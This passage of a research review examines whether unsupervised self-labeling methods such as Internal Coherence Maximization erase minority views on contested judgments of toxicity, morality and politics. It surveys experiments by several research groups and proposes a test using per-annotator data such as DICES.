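*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison, testing 13 base models and their assistant-trained versions. A score of 100 means the model's probabilities match the human answers exactly, and 0 means they are no better overall than giving every option the same probability. On questions where people mostly agreed, assistant training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and training lowered the score when normalized entropy (0 for unanimity, 1 for an even split) passed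 about 0.8.

On a question with two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76% to 24%. The Fox News tweet's 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.97, in the range where base models did better.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to the two stages of training. Pretraining penalizes a model for giving a low probability to anything people write, so the model learns to cover many views. Reinforcement learning rewards it for concentrating on one high-scoring answer. In a statistical breakdown, assistant training added 6.46 points directly, probably because the model followed instructions better, but subtracted 1.74 points by making its answers less varied.

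Base models could also do well on divisive questions without having learned anything about people's opinions. A model that gave every option the same probability on every question would do badly when people agree and well when they split evenly. Comparing it with a confident assistant would produce the same downward trend.

This is a realistic concern. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* found that larger base models often gave the answer options nearly equal probabilities, regardless of how people had answered. Its models were old, such as GPT-2 and LLaMA, but the newer base models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested also averaged 92% of the maximum possible entropy, compared with 27% for assistants. Still, the best base model in SimBench scored 15.9, so it must have captured something about human opinion. The best assistant, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

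Differences in how the models were questioned also explain some of the conflict. Hu and colleagues read probabilities directly from base models but asked assistants to write out percentages, because that worked much better for assistants. Santurkar and colleagues had read probabilities from both kinds of model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) suggests that an assistant may be able to describe a spread of answers correctly and still fail to reproduce it when it answers repeatedly. The extreme answers of text-davinci-003 therefore don't prove that it had lost all information about the other views.

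ICM keeps only the more probable label, so its results depend more on which answer the base model finds slightly more probable than on whether the model reproduces the spread of opinion. When the probabilities are nearly equal, the wording of the claim or the order of the examples could easily determine which label ICM keeps.

There is less evidence on humor and moral choices. The five best models in SimBench, all assistants, often predicted joke ratings less accurately than if they had given every rating equal probability. They also did worse on moral dilemmas than on ordinary opinion surveys. SimBench suggests that safety training may prevent assistants from reproducing unusual views. If so, base models might do better on jokes, but the published breakdown by dataset covers only those five assistants.

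### Is there an "internet-averaged view"?

The phrase "internet-averaged view" could mean a literal average, a mixture of views, the most common view or the outlook of a particular group. A literal average can be a view that nobody holds. If half of all writers rate a joke 1 and half rate it 5, the average is 3. Base models' ratings often average near the middle of the scale, but this could happen because the models spread probability evenly over the scale, without averaging anyone's opinions.

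Pretraining roughly teaches a model to reproduce a mixture of views, in proportion to how often each appears in the text. The proportions depend on the kind of document the prompt resembles, so the mixture would differ by context. These studies compared models with people, and none counted how often each view appears in a model's training text. A mismatch could therefore mean either that the text was unrepresentative or that the model learned it badly.

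The clearest case of a model adopting the most common view is text-davinci-003, though that view was the most common among liberals and moderates, not across the internet. The evidence is reasonably consistent that assistants match White annotators better than Black annotators. For base models, most of the apparent racial gap in agreement disappears with better controls, and the groups they match best vary by topic.

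The argument for majority-view collapse depends on the base model leaning toward the standard most writers apply. This is plausible, but these studies don't establish it for toxicity, humor or morality. A researcher could test it on a model with public training text by counting how often writers in that text call jokes about violence harmless or offensive. The researcher would then poll people about a set of such jokes and have the base model label the same ones, using several prompt wordings that name no group. If the model's more probable label matched the more common judgment in the text even where the poll disagreed, "internet majority" would be a fair description of the model's default view. If the label changed with the wording, the model would have no single default view for ICM to amplify.

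## What have experiments on moral, toxicity and preference data shown?

Researchers have run ICM and related methods on judgments of helpfulness, morality, toxicity and politics. Most of these experiments compared the labels with one right answer per item, so they show how accurate the labels were but little about whose judgments the labels left out.

### What a test of collapse needs

A dataset can reveal majority-view collapse only if it records each annotator's label and includes items on which camps differ. Researchers must also report how often the model's labels match each camp's, because methods with the same overall accuracy can differ on this. In the ten-tweet example, suppose two methods each match the majority label on nine tweets, so both are 90% accurate. The first differs from the majority by labeling a joke about violence offensive, as the strict camp does, so it agrees with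 that camp on seven tweets. The second mislabels a tweet on which all five annotators agree, so it agrees with the strict camp on only five tweets.

None of the main experiments meets all three requirements:

| Experiment | Each annotator's label? | Items on which camps differ? | Agreement with each camp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, helpfulness and harmlessness | Four per test pair, merged by vote | Probably some, but no separate results | No |
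| Alizadeh and colleagues, everyday morality | No | Probably some, but no separate results | No |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, ethical scenarios | No | Few, because of a consensus filter | No |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, human rights | No | No | No |
| Canavan and colleagues, political opinions | No | Yes, liberal and conservative positions | Partly |

Mahbub and colleagues report results for each group, but their prompts name the group, and they score the model against that group's most common answer. Their experiments therefore test whether a model can give a requested view, not which view it gives when no group is named.

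### Helpfulness and harmlessness

In the Alpaca test by Wen and colleagues, a Llama model trained on ICM's labels reached 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% when trained on human labels. A majority vote of four people decided the right answer for each of the 933 test pairs, while each human training label came from one person. The team presents the higher accuracy as ICM beating crowdsourced human supervision, and considers it remarkable because even people struggle to grasp such broad concepts.

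However, this answer key rewards agreement with the majority. Suppose that on some pairs, 60% of people prefer the more lenient reply and 40% the stricter one. Four people drawn at random will not always have a lenient majority, and sometimes they will tie. If a coin flip settles ties, the vote favors the lenient reply 65% of the time. Three ways of labeling these pairs would then score as follows:

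| Labels on the contested pairs | Expected match with the vote of four |
|---|---|
| Always the larger camp's choice | 65% |
| The choice of one random person per pair | 53% |
| Always the smaller camp's choice | 35% |

Labels that reproduce the actual spread of opinion score 12 points lower than labels that leave out the minority view. If a fifth of the test pairs were like this and two methods did equally well on the rest, the method that erased the minority view would score 2.4 points higher overall. ICM's advantage was almost exactly that size, but nobody knows how many of the pairs were contested.

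This calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because the model trained on human labels had to generalize from about 2,000 training pairs to the test pairs, which would have averaged out some of the differences between annotators. That model may therefore have leaned toward the majority too, though less consistently. Some of the single-person labels were presumably mistakes, and avoiding those is a real improvement. The result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

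More human labels might reverse the result of the comparison. Shrivastava and colleagues found that simple unsupervised methods no longer performed as well as training on correct labels when the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. They suggest that large training runs teach the model something new instead of only bringing out what it has already learned. A model trained on 30,000 human labels for a contested concept could learn which cases a particular group of annotators thinks the concept covers.

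The Alpaca result still gives weak evidence about whether ICM favors majority or minority standards. If ICM's labels had followed a small group's standard on a large share of the pairs, they probably would not have matched the vote of four better than ordinary human labels did. ICM also beat labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant. Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge each pair ten times, kept its most frequent answer and trained Llama on the results, which gave 65.2%. They suspect that the human data used to train GPT-4o limits its judgment of helpfulness and harmlessness.

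These differences are small. Accuracy varied by less than a point between runs, but with 933 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about three points. Testing the methods on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this margin suggests.

Reanalyzing the four existing votes on each pair could show whether ICM's advantage comes mostly from unanimous pairs or from pairs that split three to one. An advantage mostly on unanimous pairs would reflect fewer mistakes, while one mostly on split pairs would mean that ICM's labels match the majority view where people disagree. The votes would have to include annotator identities to show whether the dissenters form a consistent group.

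### The Claude reward models

Wen and colleagues also tested their method at a scale closer to commercial training. They trained reward models based on two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the larger Claude 4 Sonnet, and evaluated them on RewardBench, a benchmark of reply pairs with one reply marked as better. Average accuracy was 63% for Haiku and 74% for Sonnet with ICM's labels for 512 pairs, and rose to 69% and 79% with labels for 5,000 pairs.

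A reward model trained on 5,000 ICM labels clearly beat one trained on 512 production-grade human labels. With 5,000 labels of each kind, the ICM labels gave slightly better results for Haiku but worse results for Sonnet. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, most of the reward models did little better than chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

Wen and colleagues then used the Sonnet reward models to train two assistants over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. The assistants performed about equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels improved faster, 2.5 times as fast on chat tasks. Wen and colleagues don't explain the difference in speed. Labels that follow a single standard may produce more uniform rewards, which an assistant can learn to satisfy more quickly. If so, the faster learning could be a side effect of leaving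 out conflicting judgments.

The final grades came from a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, which gives each reply a single score. The assistant trained without human labels got higher grades on safety, but in DICES even the crowd's majority and the safety expert often disagreed about what was safe. The higher grades therefore show that the assistant's replies came closer to the reward model's standard of safety, without showing which people would share that standard.

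### Everyday morality

Alizadeh and colleagues tested ICM on moral judgments with four base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo2 13B). They drew their first sample, of 2,024 items, from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments on questions such as whether it is polite to quit a job with no notice. Its creators present it as a record of what the participants thought, not as a moral standard.

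ICM's labels matched the Norm Bank's answers at least 81% of the time with every model. Without examples, the smaller Llama did only slightly better than guessing, and the larger one reached about 75%. ICM's labels also matched more often than those from the assistant versions of all four models. For three of the models, training on ICM's labels gave slightly better results than training on the human labels.

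Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have considerable moral reasoning ability, which ICM can bring out. But the scores would be the same if the models had learned the moral views of the Norm Bank's participants, or of people like them. ICM scored 81%, so it disagreed with the answer key on nearly one item in five. Some of these disagreements may be mistakes, while others may match the answer of a sizable minority. Telling them apart would require the individual judgments.

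The second benchmark, ETHICS, contains more than 130,000 short scenarios. Alizadeh and colleagues used four of its five parts:

- *Commonsense morality*: whether someone's act was clearly wrong, such as feeding expired meat to a neighbor's dog.
- *Deontology*, or duty-based ethics: whether an excuse reasonably exempts someone from an obligation.
- *Justice*: whether someone has a good reason for believing they deserve something.
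- *Utilitarianism*, which judges acts by their effects on well-being: which of two situations is more pleasant.

The text of the paper gives the sample size as 2,024, but its table of datasets lists 1,024 items for each part, or 4,096 in total. The main results, compared with the same base models without ICM, were:

| Part of ETHICS | Base model | Accuracy without ICM | Accuracy of ICM's labels |
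|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Llama 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 8B | about 58% | 80% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 70B | under 80% | 94% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 70B | 76% | 82% |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |

These are large gains, but ETHICS excludes ambiguous scenarios, for example by keeping only those on which at least four of five annotators agreed. It would not include a case like the Fox News tweet. The wording also favors easy cases, since the commonsense claim is that an act was "clearly wrong".

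A consensus filter leaves some contested cases in. If 60% of people consider an act wrong, at least four of five random annotators will still agree 42% of the time. In about a fifth of the cases that pass, the label will be the minority's answer, because at least four of the annotators held that view. A model could hardly reach 96% on a test with many contested cases, so the commonsense sample probably contains few of them. ICM's high accuracy there shows that it can recover moral judgments that most people share, but is little evidence of how it handles divided ones.

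The models may also have seen some of these scenarios during training. ETHICS dates from 2021, years before the release of the four models. Wen and colleagues argue that low accuracy without examples makes contamination less worrying on their own benchmarks. The same argument applies to Mistral's 67%, but the search may still have helped the model recall answers it had only partly memorized.

The gains were smallest on utilitarianism. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences for several people. People may also agree less on the answers in this part, which would lower accuracy even if the model reasoned well about consequences. One of the paper's examples compares two games of hide-and-seek with a younger brother, one that makes him giggle and another that tires him out enough for a nap. Which game is more pleasant seems partly a matter of taste.

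### Human rights

For a test of social bias, Alizadeh and colleagues used 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, each combined with 213 social groups. An example is "women have the right to equal pay". A model makes an error when it denies a group one of these rights, or when it accepts a statement that violates one, such as that the group is held in slavery. Averaged over the four models, the error rates on the 8,094 statements were:

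| Method | Errors |
|---|---|
| Base models | 11.97% |
| Assistant versions | 9.85% |
| ICM | 4.1% |

Searching for coherent labels suits this test because the right answer for each statement is the same for all 213 groups. If the base model labels a statement about a right "True" for most groups, "True" becomes easier to predict for the rest. This tendency corrects errors here, but on a contested concept it could remove a minority's answers.

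Some of the errors may be descriptions of the world rather than moral judgments. The benchmark pairs every group with every right, so it includes the statement that people from North Korea have the right to leave any country, including their own. A model that answers "False" may only be describing the situation in North Korea. All the models made fewer errors when the statements said "should have the right" instead.

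ICM reduced errors least for groups defined by religion, sexual orientation or gender identity. One possible reason is that these groups' legal rights differ greatly between countries, so a description of the world would contain more exceptions. Another is that the training text contains more open conflict over their rights. The paper doesn't test either explanation. These three categories make up only 18% of the statements, so the average of 4.1% mostly reflects other groups.

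The human-rights test concerns the people its statements describe, not the people who judge those statements. A model could affirm the rights of every religious group and still label jokes about religion by a standard that most religious people reject. Fewer errors on the test therefore suggest less prejudice but are not evidence about majority-view collapse.

### A moral reward model

The preprint by Alizadeh and colleagues also describes a reward-model trial that the published conference version omits. ICM first labeled 4,000 items from the Norm Bank. A Mistral-based model trained on these labels then labeled the rest of a training set of about 199,000 items, and the final reward model was trained on the full set. Its accuracy on new Norm Bank items was 71.3% to 75.4%, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels.

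The two reward models each trained an assistant for 10,000 episodes. The assistant whose reward model used no human labels won 71.7% of direct comparisons. The preprint doesn't identify the judge. If the judge was the winner's reward model or a similar one, the result would be close to circular.

This pipeline could spread one camp's standard widely. ICM labeled the 4,000 starting items, and a model trained on those labels labeled the other 195,000. If ICM had adopted the lenient camp's standard, the second model's labels would probably have followed it too. The final dataset would look very consistent when checked, because one model produced nearly all its labels.

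### When another feature is more salient

As the opening section described, Canavan and colleagues found that a feature more salient to the model can override the one named in the prompt. They did not run ICM. Their closest method was bootstrapping, and they also tested several kinds of probes, which are simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activations as input instead of its written answer.

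Their political statements came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, and a statement's correctness was unrelated to its political stance. When the prompt was about stance, every method mostly followed stance, as it should, but when the prompt was about correctness, only one type of combined probe followed correctness more closely than stance.

The test on news comments is more relevant to toxicity. The prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but the labels from every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. Toxicity seems to be highly salient to the model, unlike the preference for poems about the sun in Wen and colleagues' failed test, so ICM could probably find some notion of toxicity easily. The experiment doesn't show whose notion that would be, because it compared the labels with a single answer for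 each comment.

Political leaning could also distort offensiveness labels. Leonardelli and colleagues' tweets are about COVID-19, the 2020 US election and racial justice. A model asked which of them are offensive might partly sort them by political side. Its labels would then agree more with annotators from one party, and an analyst could mistake this for a preference for the majority's standard of offensiveness.

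Canavan and colleagues also added distracting features to pairs of solutions to math problems. In one version, the prompt included a professor's answer, which was wrong half the time, and most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by no more than 5 points, and a change of tense by no more than 2. Evidence of what someone else believes can therefore sway labels even when a calculation could settle the question. It might have more influence on labels for comments that report other people's reactions, where no calculation is available.

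Another test used datasets with very few positive cases, a relevant condition because most comments on ordinary websites are not toxic. The methods learned poorly to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones when the data contained only or almost only safe sequences. Given one random sequence of each kind, no method that learned from this data rated the malicious one as more suspicious more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Results on math problems were better, so a skewed dataset doesn't always cause failure.

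### Confidence on political opinions

For the mixture of math solutions and political opinions described earlier, Canavan and colleagues measured confidence by asking how much of the total variation in scores came from the math:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

G is the set of scores on math solutions and P is the set of scores on political opinions. Var is the variance, which measures how widely the scores spread, and μ is their average. If correct solutions score 1, incorrect ones score −1 and all the opinions score 0, relative confidence is 100%. If half the opinions instead score 1 and half score −1, relative confidence falls to 50%.

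When the math and opinion scores have the same average, the results below 60% mean the opinion scores spread at least 82% as widely as the math scores. Confidence therefore didn't fall much, if at all, on questions without an agreed answer.

Relative confidence can also be low when the method takes no side on any opinion. In the example above, it would be only 33% if every opinion scored exactly 2. Some of the probes failed in roughly this way, by separating math from politics. This failure is an artifact of the mixed dataset and has little bearing on contested concepts.

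*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a blog post about the same experiments, reports that bootstrapping failed because it ended up labeling all the politically liberal answers as correct. The prompt contained only a question, an answer and the words "I think this claim is", with no instruction to judge as a liberal would.

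Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a collapse. The opinions represent two opposing camps, the method is closely related to ICM, and one camp lost on every item. But the result does not show that the majority won, because the researchers did not poll anyone about these opinions. The liberal answers may have won because they are more common in the training text, easier to predict from one another or closer to what the model associates with the word "correct". A language model had also rewritten the opinions to fit the question format, which may have made one side sound more reasonable.

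To estimate the best achievable performance, the researchers trained a probe with correct labels for the math questions and a target of 0.5, meaning uncertain, for the opinion questions. It performed well, so the model's activations contain enough information to tell the two kinds of question apart. The unsupervised methods were not designed to use that information, since the labels they produce are meant to be true or false.

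### What combining methods achieved

If a single method finds the wrong feature, a combination of several might include the right one. Canavan and colleagues combined up to 256 probes in two ways. The first, consensus weighting, adds probes one at a time and reverses any probe whose answers differ from the current combination's on more than half of the items. The second gives more weight to probes that do well on an easy task with known answers, such as picking the larger of two numbers.

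Combining probes built from the main patterns of variation in the model's activations avoided the mistake with PolitiFact statements. But similar combinations still confused toxicity with sexual explicitness, and they did not lower confidence on the political opinions enough to meet the researchers' goal.

Consensus weighting would be a doubtful remedy for majority-view collapse in any case, because it assumes that one answer is right and that probes that disagree with the others are wrong. If some probes captured the strict standard for offensiveness and more captured the lenient one, the combined result would tend to follow the lenient standard. A developer who wanted to keep both views would need to examine the probes separately.

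### What happens on divided items?

Supervised classifiers that do well on items annotators agree on do worse on contested ones. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli and colleagues trained classifiers on the majority labels in their tweet dataset. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was about 0.91 on tweets that all five annotators had labeled the same way and about 0.62 on tweets that split them three to two. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) repeated the comparison with several other models and found the same decline.

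A classifier can score low on the divided tweets even if it always predicts the population's majority view. Suppose 60% of people consider a tweet inoffensive. When five annotators split three to two on it, the majority label will be "not offensive" only 60% of the time, because people with the minority view sometimes make up three of the five. A classifier that always predicted the more common view would match the label on only 60% of such tweets. Accuracy against the majority label of a small panel therefore can't show whether ICM has found the population's majority view.

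*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) used HateXplain, a dataset of posts labeled by annotators, to compare models trained on majority labels, soft labels and each annotator's labels separately. None of the models became accurate on posts near the boundary between hateful and offensive. One became suitably uncertain about these posts, but the paper concludes that their labels were never reliable.

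When two annotators gave a boundary post different labels, they often highlighted some of the same words as evidence. In 73% of these pairs, at least 30% of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. The paper takes this as a sign that the annotators had different thresholds. If the same is true of offensiveness, a strict and a lenient set of labels could both be very coherent, since each would apply a different threshold to the same cues.

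No published study appears to have run ICM on toxicity, humor or offensiveness data with individual annotators' labels. The closest method may be in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026), a paper on detecting implicit hate speech. An initial model labels comments as "hate" or "no hate", and further models train on separate parts of these labels. The models then vote on the labels, and only those that stay the same after the vote are used in the final training.

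This method could lose minority views by leaving out the comments that reveal them. If the models are least consistent on comments that also divide people, the vote will tend to exclude those comments. The final model will then learn mainly from clear cases, but it will still label contested comments, using whatever cutoff it inferred from the clear ones.

### The missing experiment

DICES is a good starting point for the missing test because all its raters judged the same 350 conversations. It is much harder to tell which people share a standard when each tweet has only five annotators. Researchers could use half of the DICES conversations to group raters who tend to agree, and the other half for testing. The halves should be separate because some raters will agree by chance on any given set, and a group based on that agreement would look like people who share a standard.

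ICM would label the test conversations without seeing any human labels or the name of any group. The researchers would repeat the search from many random starts and with several wordings of the question. They would then look only at conversations on which the camps' own majorities differ, and count how often ICM's labels match each camp. The possible results support different explanations:

| ICM's labels on the divided conversations | Most likely explanation |
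|---|---|
| Match the larger camp, even when the smaller one is more consistent | Majority-view collapse |
| Match the more consistent camp, even when it is smaller | Coherence favors the most predictable view |
| Match different camps in different runs | The random starting labels decide |
| Match neither camp, but follow a feature such as political leaning | Salience overrides the question |

Datasets in which the larger camp is less consistent would be the most informative, because when the larger camp is more consistent, majority-view collapse and a preference for predictable views produce the same labels. Researchers can't fix this by adding or removing raters, since ICM takes no input from raters and its labels wouldn't change. They would have to repeat the test on several populations and concepts, including humor, for which no comparable result exists.

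Mahbub and colleagues repeated each ICM search from several random starts and kept the highest-scoring labels. In the earlier two-camp calculation, choosing the highest-scoring run favored the smaller, more consistent camp, while a typical single run favored the larger one. A test of collapse should therefore report both the highest-scoring run and the share of all runs that match each camp.

Together, the runs could also show whether ICM preserves any of the spread of opinion among annotators. Suppose 15 of 20 runs label the Fox News tweet "not offensive", a split of 75% to 25%. The annotators split 60% to 40%, so the earth mover's distance from the runs to the annotators is 0.15. If all 20 runs gave the majority label, the distance would be 0.40. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) uses the same measure to check how well models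 preserve the diversity of toxicity and offensiveness ratings.

The researchers should also train a model on the labels and test it on new conversations, because a minority view that remains in a few labels after the search could still disappear during training. Comparing that model with one trained on ordinary majority labels would show whether self-labeling loses more minority views than the usual method does.

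The main difficulty is the small number of divided items. If the camps differ on 30% of the 175 test conversations, only about 50 remain, and a measured rate of agreement could be off by 14 percentage points in either direction. The real uncertainty would be larger because ICM chooses each label in light of the others, so the labels are not independent. Combining several datasets would help.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. One ICM search took Mahbub and colleagues four to six hours, so 20 searches of similar size would take about 80 to 120 hours. Long conversations would take more time, and they would all have to fit in the model's context window together.

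## Can a model recover minority views when told whose view to label?

A developer who already knows that two groups disagree can run a separate ICM search for each, naming the group in the prompt, instead of accepting whichever view a single search produces. Mahbub and colleagues did this for 13 countries, three American political affiliations and four conversational styles. Their results are the best evidence so far that self-labeling doesn't have to collapse to one view, although each search still targets the majority view within a group.

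### One search per group

In the survey experiments, each item combines a question, a possible answer and a claim about how a group would respond. One question asks whether women should have equal rights with men, and the claim is that "The majority of people from Brazil would answer this question as: 'Should'". A base model labels these claims "True" or "False", and ICM searches for the labels about Brazil that best predict one another, without using any Brazilians' answers.

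The labeled claims then become examples in the prompt of an assistant, the chat-trained version of the same model, which judges new claims about Brazil. For comparison, the team gave the assistant the same examples with labels taken from Brazil's real survey results. They used four datasets:

- *GlobalOpinionQA* contains international survey questions. The team kept 180 that had answers from all 13 countries.
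- *OpinionQA* contains Pew Research Center questions, with separate answers for Democrats, Republicans and Independents.
- *Persona-Tailoring* contains pairs of replies. The model must choose the one that suits a style, such as "direct, concise, fact-first".
- *OvertonBench* contains political questions that the assistant answers in its own words. Another language model scores from 0 to 5 how well each answer represents a political group, and its scores correlate strongly with human ratings (0.88).

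With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM's labels worked about as well as the real ones:

| Dataset | Examples labeled by ICM | Examples with real labels |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| OvertonBench | 4.29 | 4.44 |

When the prompt still named the group but included no examples, the assistant reached only 63.9% on GlobalOpinionQA and 69.5% on OpinionQA. *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a thesis from the same university, reports the same OpinionQA results and slightly lower ones for Persona-Tailoring, at 77.4% with ICM's labels and 78.0% with real ones.

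These averages don't show how well the labels adapt to the group named in the prompt. ICM's OpinionQA labels matched the majority answer 89% of the time for Democrats and 90% for Republicans. Using the same labels for both parties could do equally well if their majorities differed on at most about a fifth of the questions. Mahbub and colleagues don't report how often the majorities differ, or how accurate the labels are when they do. They also didn't try examples from the wrong group, such as German answers for a question about Brazil. If those worked nearly as well, the gain would come from the model understanding the task better rather than from knowledge of Brazil.

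OvertonBench offers better evidence that the method recovers a particular group's view. Without examples, the assistant represented Democrats well (4.75) but Republicans poorly (2.80). ICM's examples raised the score for Republicans to 3.88 and the score for Independents from 3.82 to 4.18, but barely changed the score for Democrats (4.80). The base model apparently contained a usable version of the Republican view that the assistant didn't produce when given only the group's name.

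### Coherent mistakes and random mistakes

About a quarter of ICM's labels for Brazil were wrong, yet labels of this quality generally steered the assistant as well as correct ones. To test whether coherence explains this, Mahbub and colleagues made a second set of labels that was just as accurate but less coherent. For example, if ICM gets 75 of 100 labels right, changing ten right labels to wrong ones and ten wrong labels to right ones keeps the accuracy at 75%, but the new mistakes don't fit the other labels as ICM's mistakes did.

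ICM's labels beat these accuracy-matched labels on all four datasets. Across six models of different sizes, they did so in 23 of 24 model-dataset combinations.

The size of the advantage is less certain. According to the main text, it was about eight points on both survey datasets, and on GlobalOpinionQA the accuracy-matched labels did no better than giving the assistant no examples (the zero-shot level). But the paper's breakdown by test portion gives these labels an average of 67.0%, three points above the zero-shot level and less than five points below ICM, and they tied with ICM's labels in one of the four portions. (The same breakdown gives 70.9% for real labels, not 71.2%.) By these figures, the accuracy-matched labels kept about 40% of ICM's gain despite being less coherent.

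In the same breakdown, examples with random labels scored 61.4%, slightly worse than no examples. But on Alpaca, one example with a random label had brought a model almost to the accuracy it reached with correct labels. Showing the format alone therefore can't explain the improvement on GlobalOpinionQA, and ICM's labels must have given the model information beyond the format.

However, the control doesn't show that coherent labels describe a group better. ICM measures coherence using the base model's predictions, and the test uses that model's chat-trained version. ICM's mistakes are labels that are likely under the base model, while the random changes create mistakes that are unlikely under it. If the base model's predictions about Brazilians were consistent but false, ICM would probably reproduce them and give them a high score.

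The same caution applies to a test of logical consistency. When a question had two opposite answers, the team asked the assistant about each one separately and checked whether it accepted exactly one. It did this more often with ICM's labels than with real ones. But public opinion can be inconsistent, so a stereotype may well produce more consistent answers than a survey.

### Where naming the group did not help

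ICM's examples substantially raised accuracy for Turkey and Jordan, but accuracy did not rise significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and it fell for Brazil. On OpinionQA, accuracy rose for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents.

Among countries, label accuracy ranged from 72% for Pakistan to 89% for Germany. It was 76% for Independents, well below the two parties. For people who prefer "dialogic, scholarly, nuanced" replies, it was only 58%, on a task where guessing gives 50%. Labels with low accuracy could still help. The Republican labels on OvertonBench were only 62.5% accurate but led to the largest gain on that benchmark.

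Mahbub and colleagues attribute the weak results to some groups being underrepresented in the training text. That may be right for Nigeria, but Britain was also among the three countries with the lowest test accuracy, and English-language text about British opinion is not scarce. The weak results for independents probably have a different cause. The team notes that people with the same political affiliation disagree on some issues. If a group splits almost evenly, the model may have plenty of information about its members and still be unable to predict the majority answer.

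More text could fix a model's lack of knowledge about a group's views, but not an even split within the group. Even splits may be the more common obstacle for toxicity or offensiveness, because people in the same demographic group often disagree about what is toxic or offensive.

How well the method works also depends on the model. On GlobalOpinionQA, only the largest Llama model fully matched the results with real labels, while the others generally recovered between half and two-thirds of the gain from real labels. On three of the four datasets, the smallest model, OLMo-3 7B, did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples. On Persona-Tailoring, though, the smaller model in each family gained more than the larger one.

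Adding groups also increases computing time. Thirteen countries with four rotating test portions require 52 sets of labels, which would take more than 200 hours at the reported four to six hours per search.

### Which questions to put to people

A few human answers might correct a search that has gone wrong. Mahbub and colleagues first ran ICM for a country and found the label that was hardest to predict from the others. They replaced it with the correct answer, kept that answer fixed and ran the search again. They did this once for each of the four test portions, so each country needed four human answers.

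They compared this with two other ways to choose the question. One picked questions at random. The other, a standard form of active learning, picked the question on which the assistant was least confident. Test accuracy for the three countries with the lowest initial results was:

| | Hardest label to predict | Assistant's least confident answer | Random question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 76% | 72% | 61% |
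| Indonesia | 61% | 54% | 54% |
| Nigeria | 70% | 37% | 42% |

The result for Nigeria is striking because each search received only one human answer. The earlier example of two camps suggests an explanation, though Mahbub and colleagues don't test it. If a model can label a set of questions in two coherent ways, one fixed answer might move the search from one labeling to the other. A question on which the two labelings conflict would be especially informative, and its label would probably be hard to predict.

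The paper describes Nigeria's improvement as more than thirty points from a "roughly even" baseline, which would put the final accuracy above 80% rather than at 70%. It also says that choosing the hardest label to predict gave the most accurate labels, but random questions did better for Indonesia (81% against 75%). All these runs used the same random seed. Even if all 180 questions counted toward a country's result, each accuracy would have a margin of error of about seven points, so the advantage of random questions for Indonesia could be chance. The other ten countries showed no significant change.

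The coherence score fell after the team added the correct answers, while accuracy rose. The search had therefore settled on labels that were more coherent but described these countries less accurately. A developer without survey data couldn't have detected this from the score.

The team also simulated the "human" answers in this experiment by looking up the majority answer in the survey, rather than asking individual people. Suppose Nigerians split 60% to 40% on a question. One randomly chosen Nigerian would give the minority's answer 40% of the time, and ICM would then have to build the rest of its labels around that answer. A poll of 25 people would identify the majority's answer about 85% of the time. But polling that many people on each of four questions would require 100 responses, so the repair takes little work only if someone has already done the survey.

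### A majority inside every group

The prompt asks what "the majority of people from Brazil" would answer, and the scoring uses the most common answer in Brazil. If Brazilians split 60% to 40%, a perfect model gives the 60% answer and leaves out the view of the other 40%. When a question has three possible answers and the split is 40%, 35% and 25%, no answer has a majority, but the scoring still counts the 40% answer as correct.

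Separate labels for each group preserve a minority view only if most people in one of the groups the developer names hold it. Suppose people over 60 make up a quarter of a population, and 55% of them find jokes about violence offensive, compared with 30% of younger people. About 36% of the whole population then objects, so a single majority label of "not offensive" matches the view of 64%. With one label per age group, the label for people over 60 changes to "offensive", but the share of people whose view matches their group's label rises only to 66%, because most of the people who object are under 60 and their group's label is still "not offensive".

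Real differences between demographic groups are often smaller than in this example. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, analyzed safety and offensiveness judgments in the DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN datasets. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups, and overall agreement was between 63% and 71%. A separate label for each demographic group would therefore miss most of the disagreement.

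Mahbub and colleagues say they also compare the predicted and actual spread of opinion within each group, but the chart they cite for this shows only accuracy. Their main results therefore don't establish that the assistant could match the actual spread.

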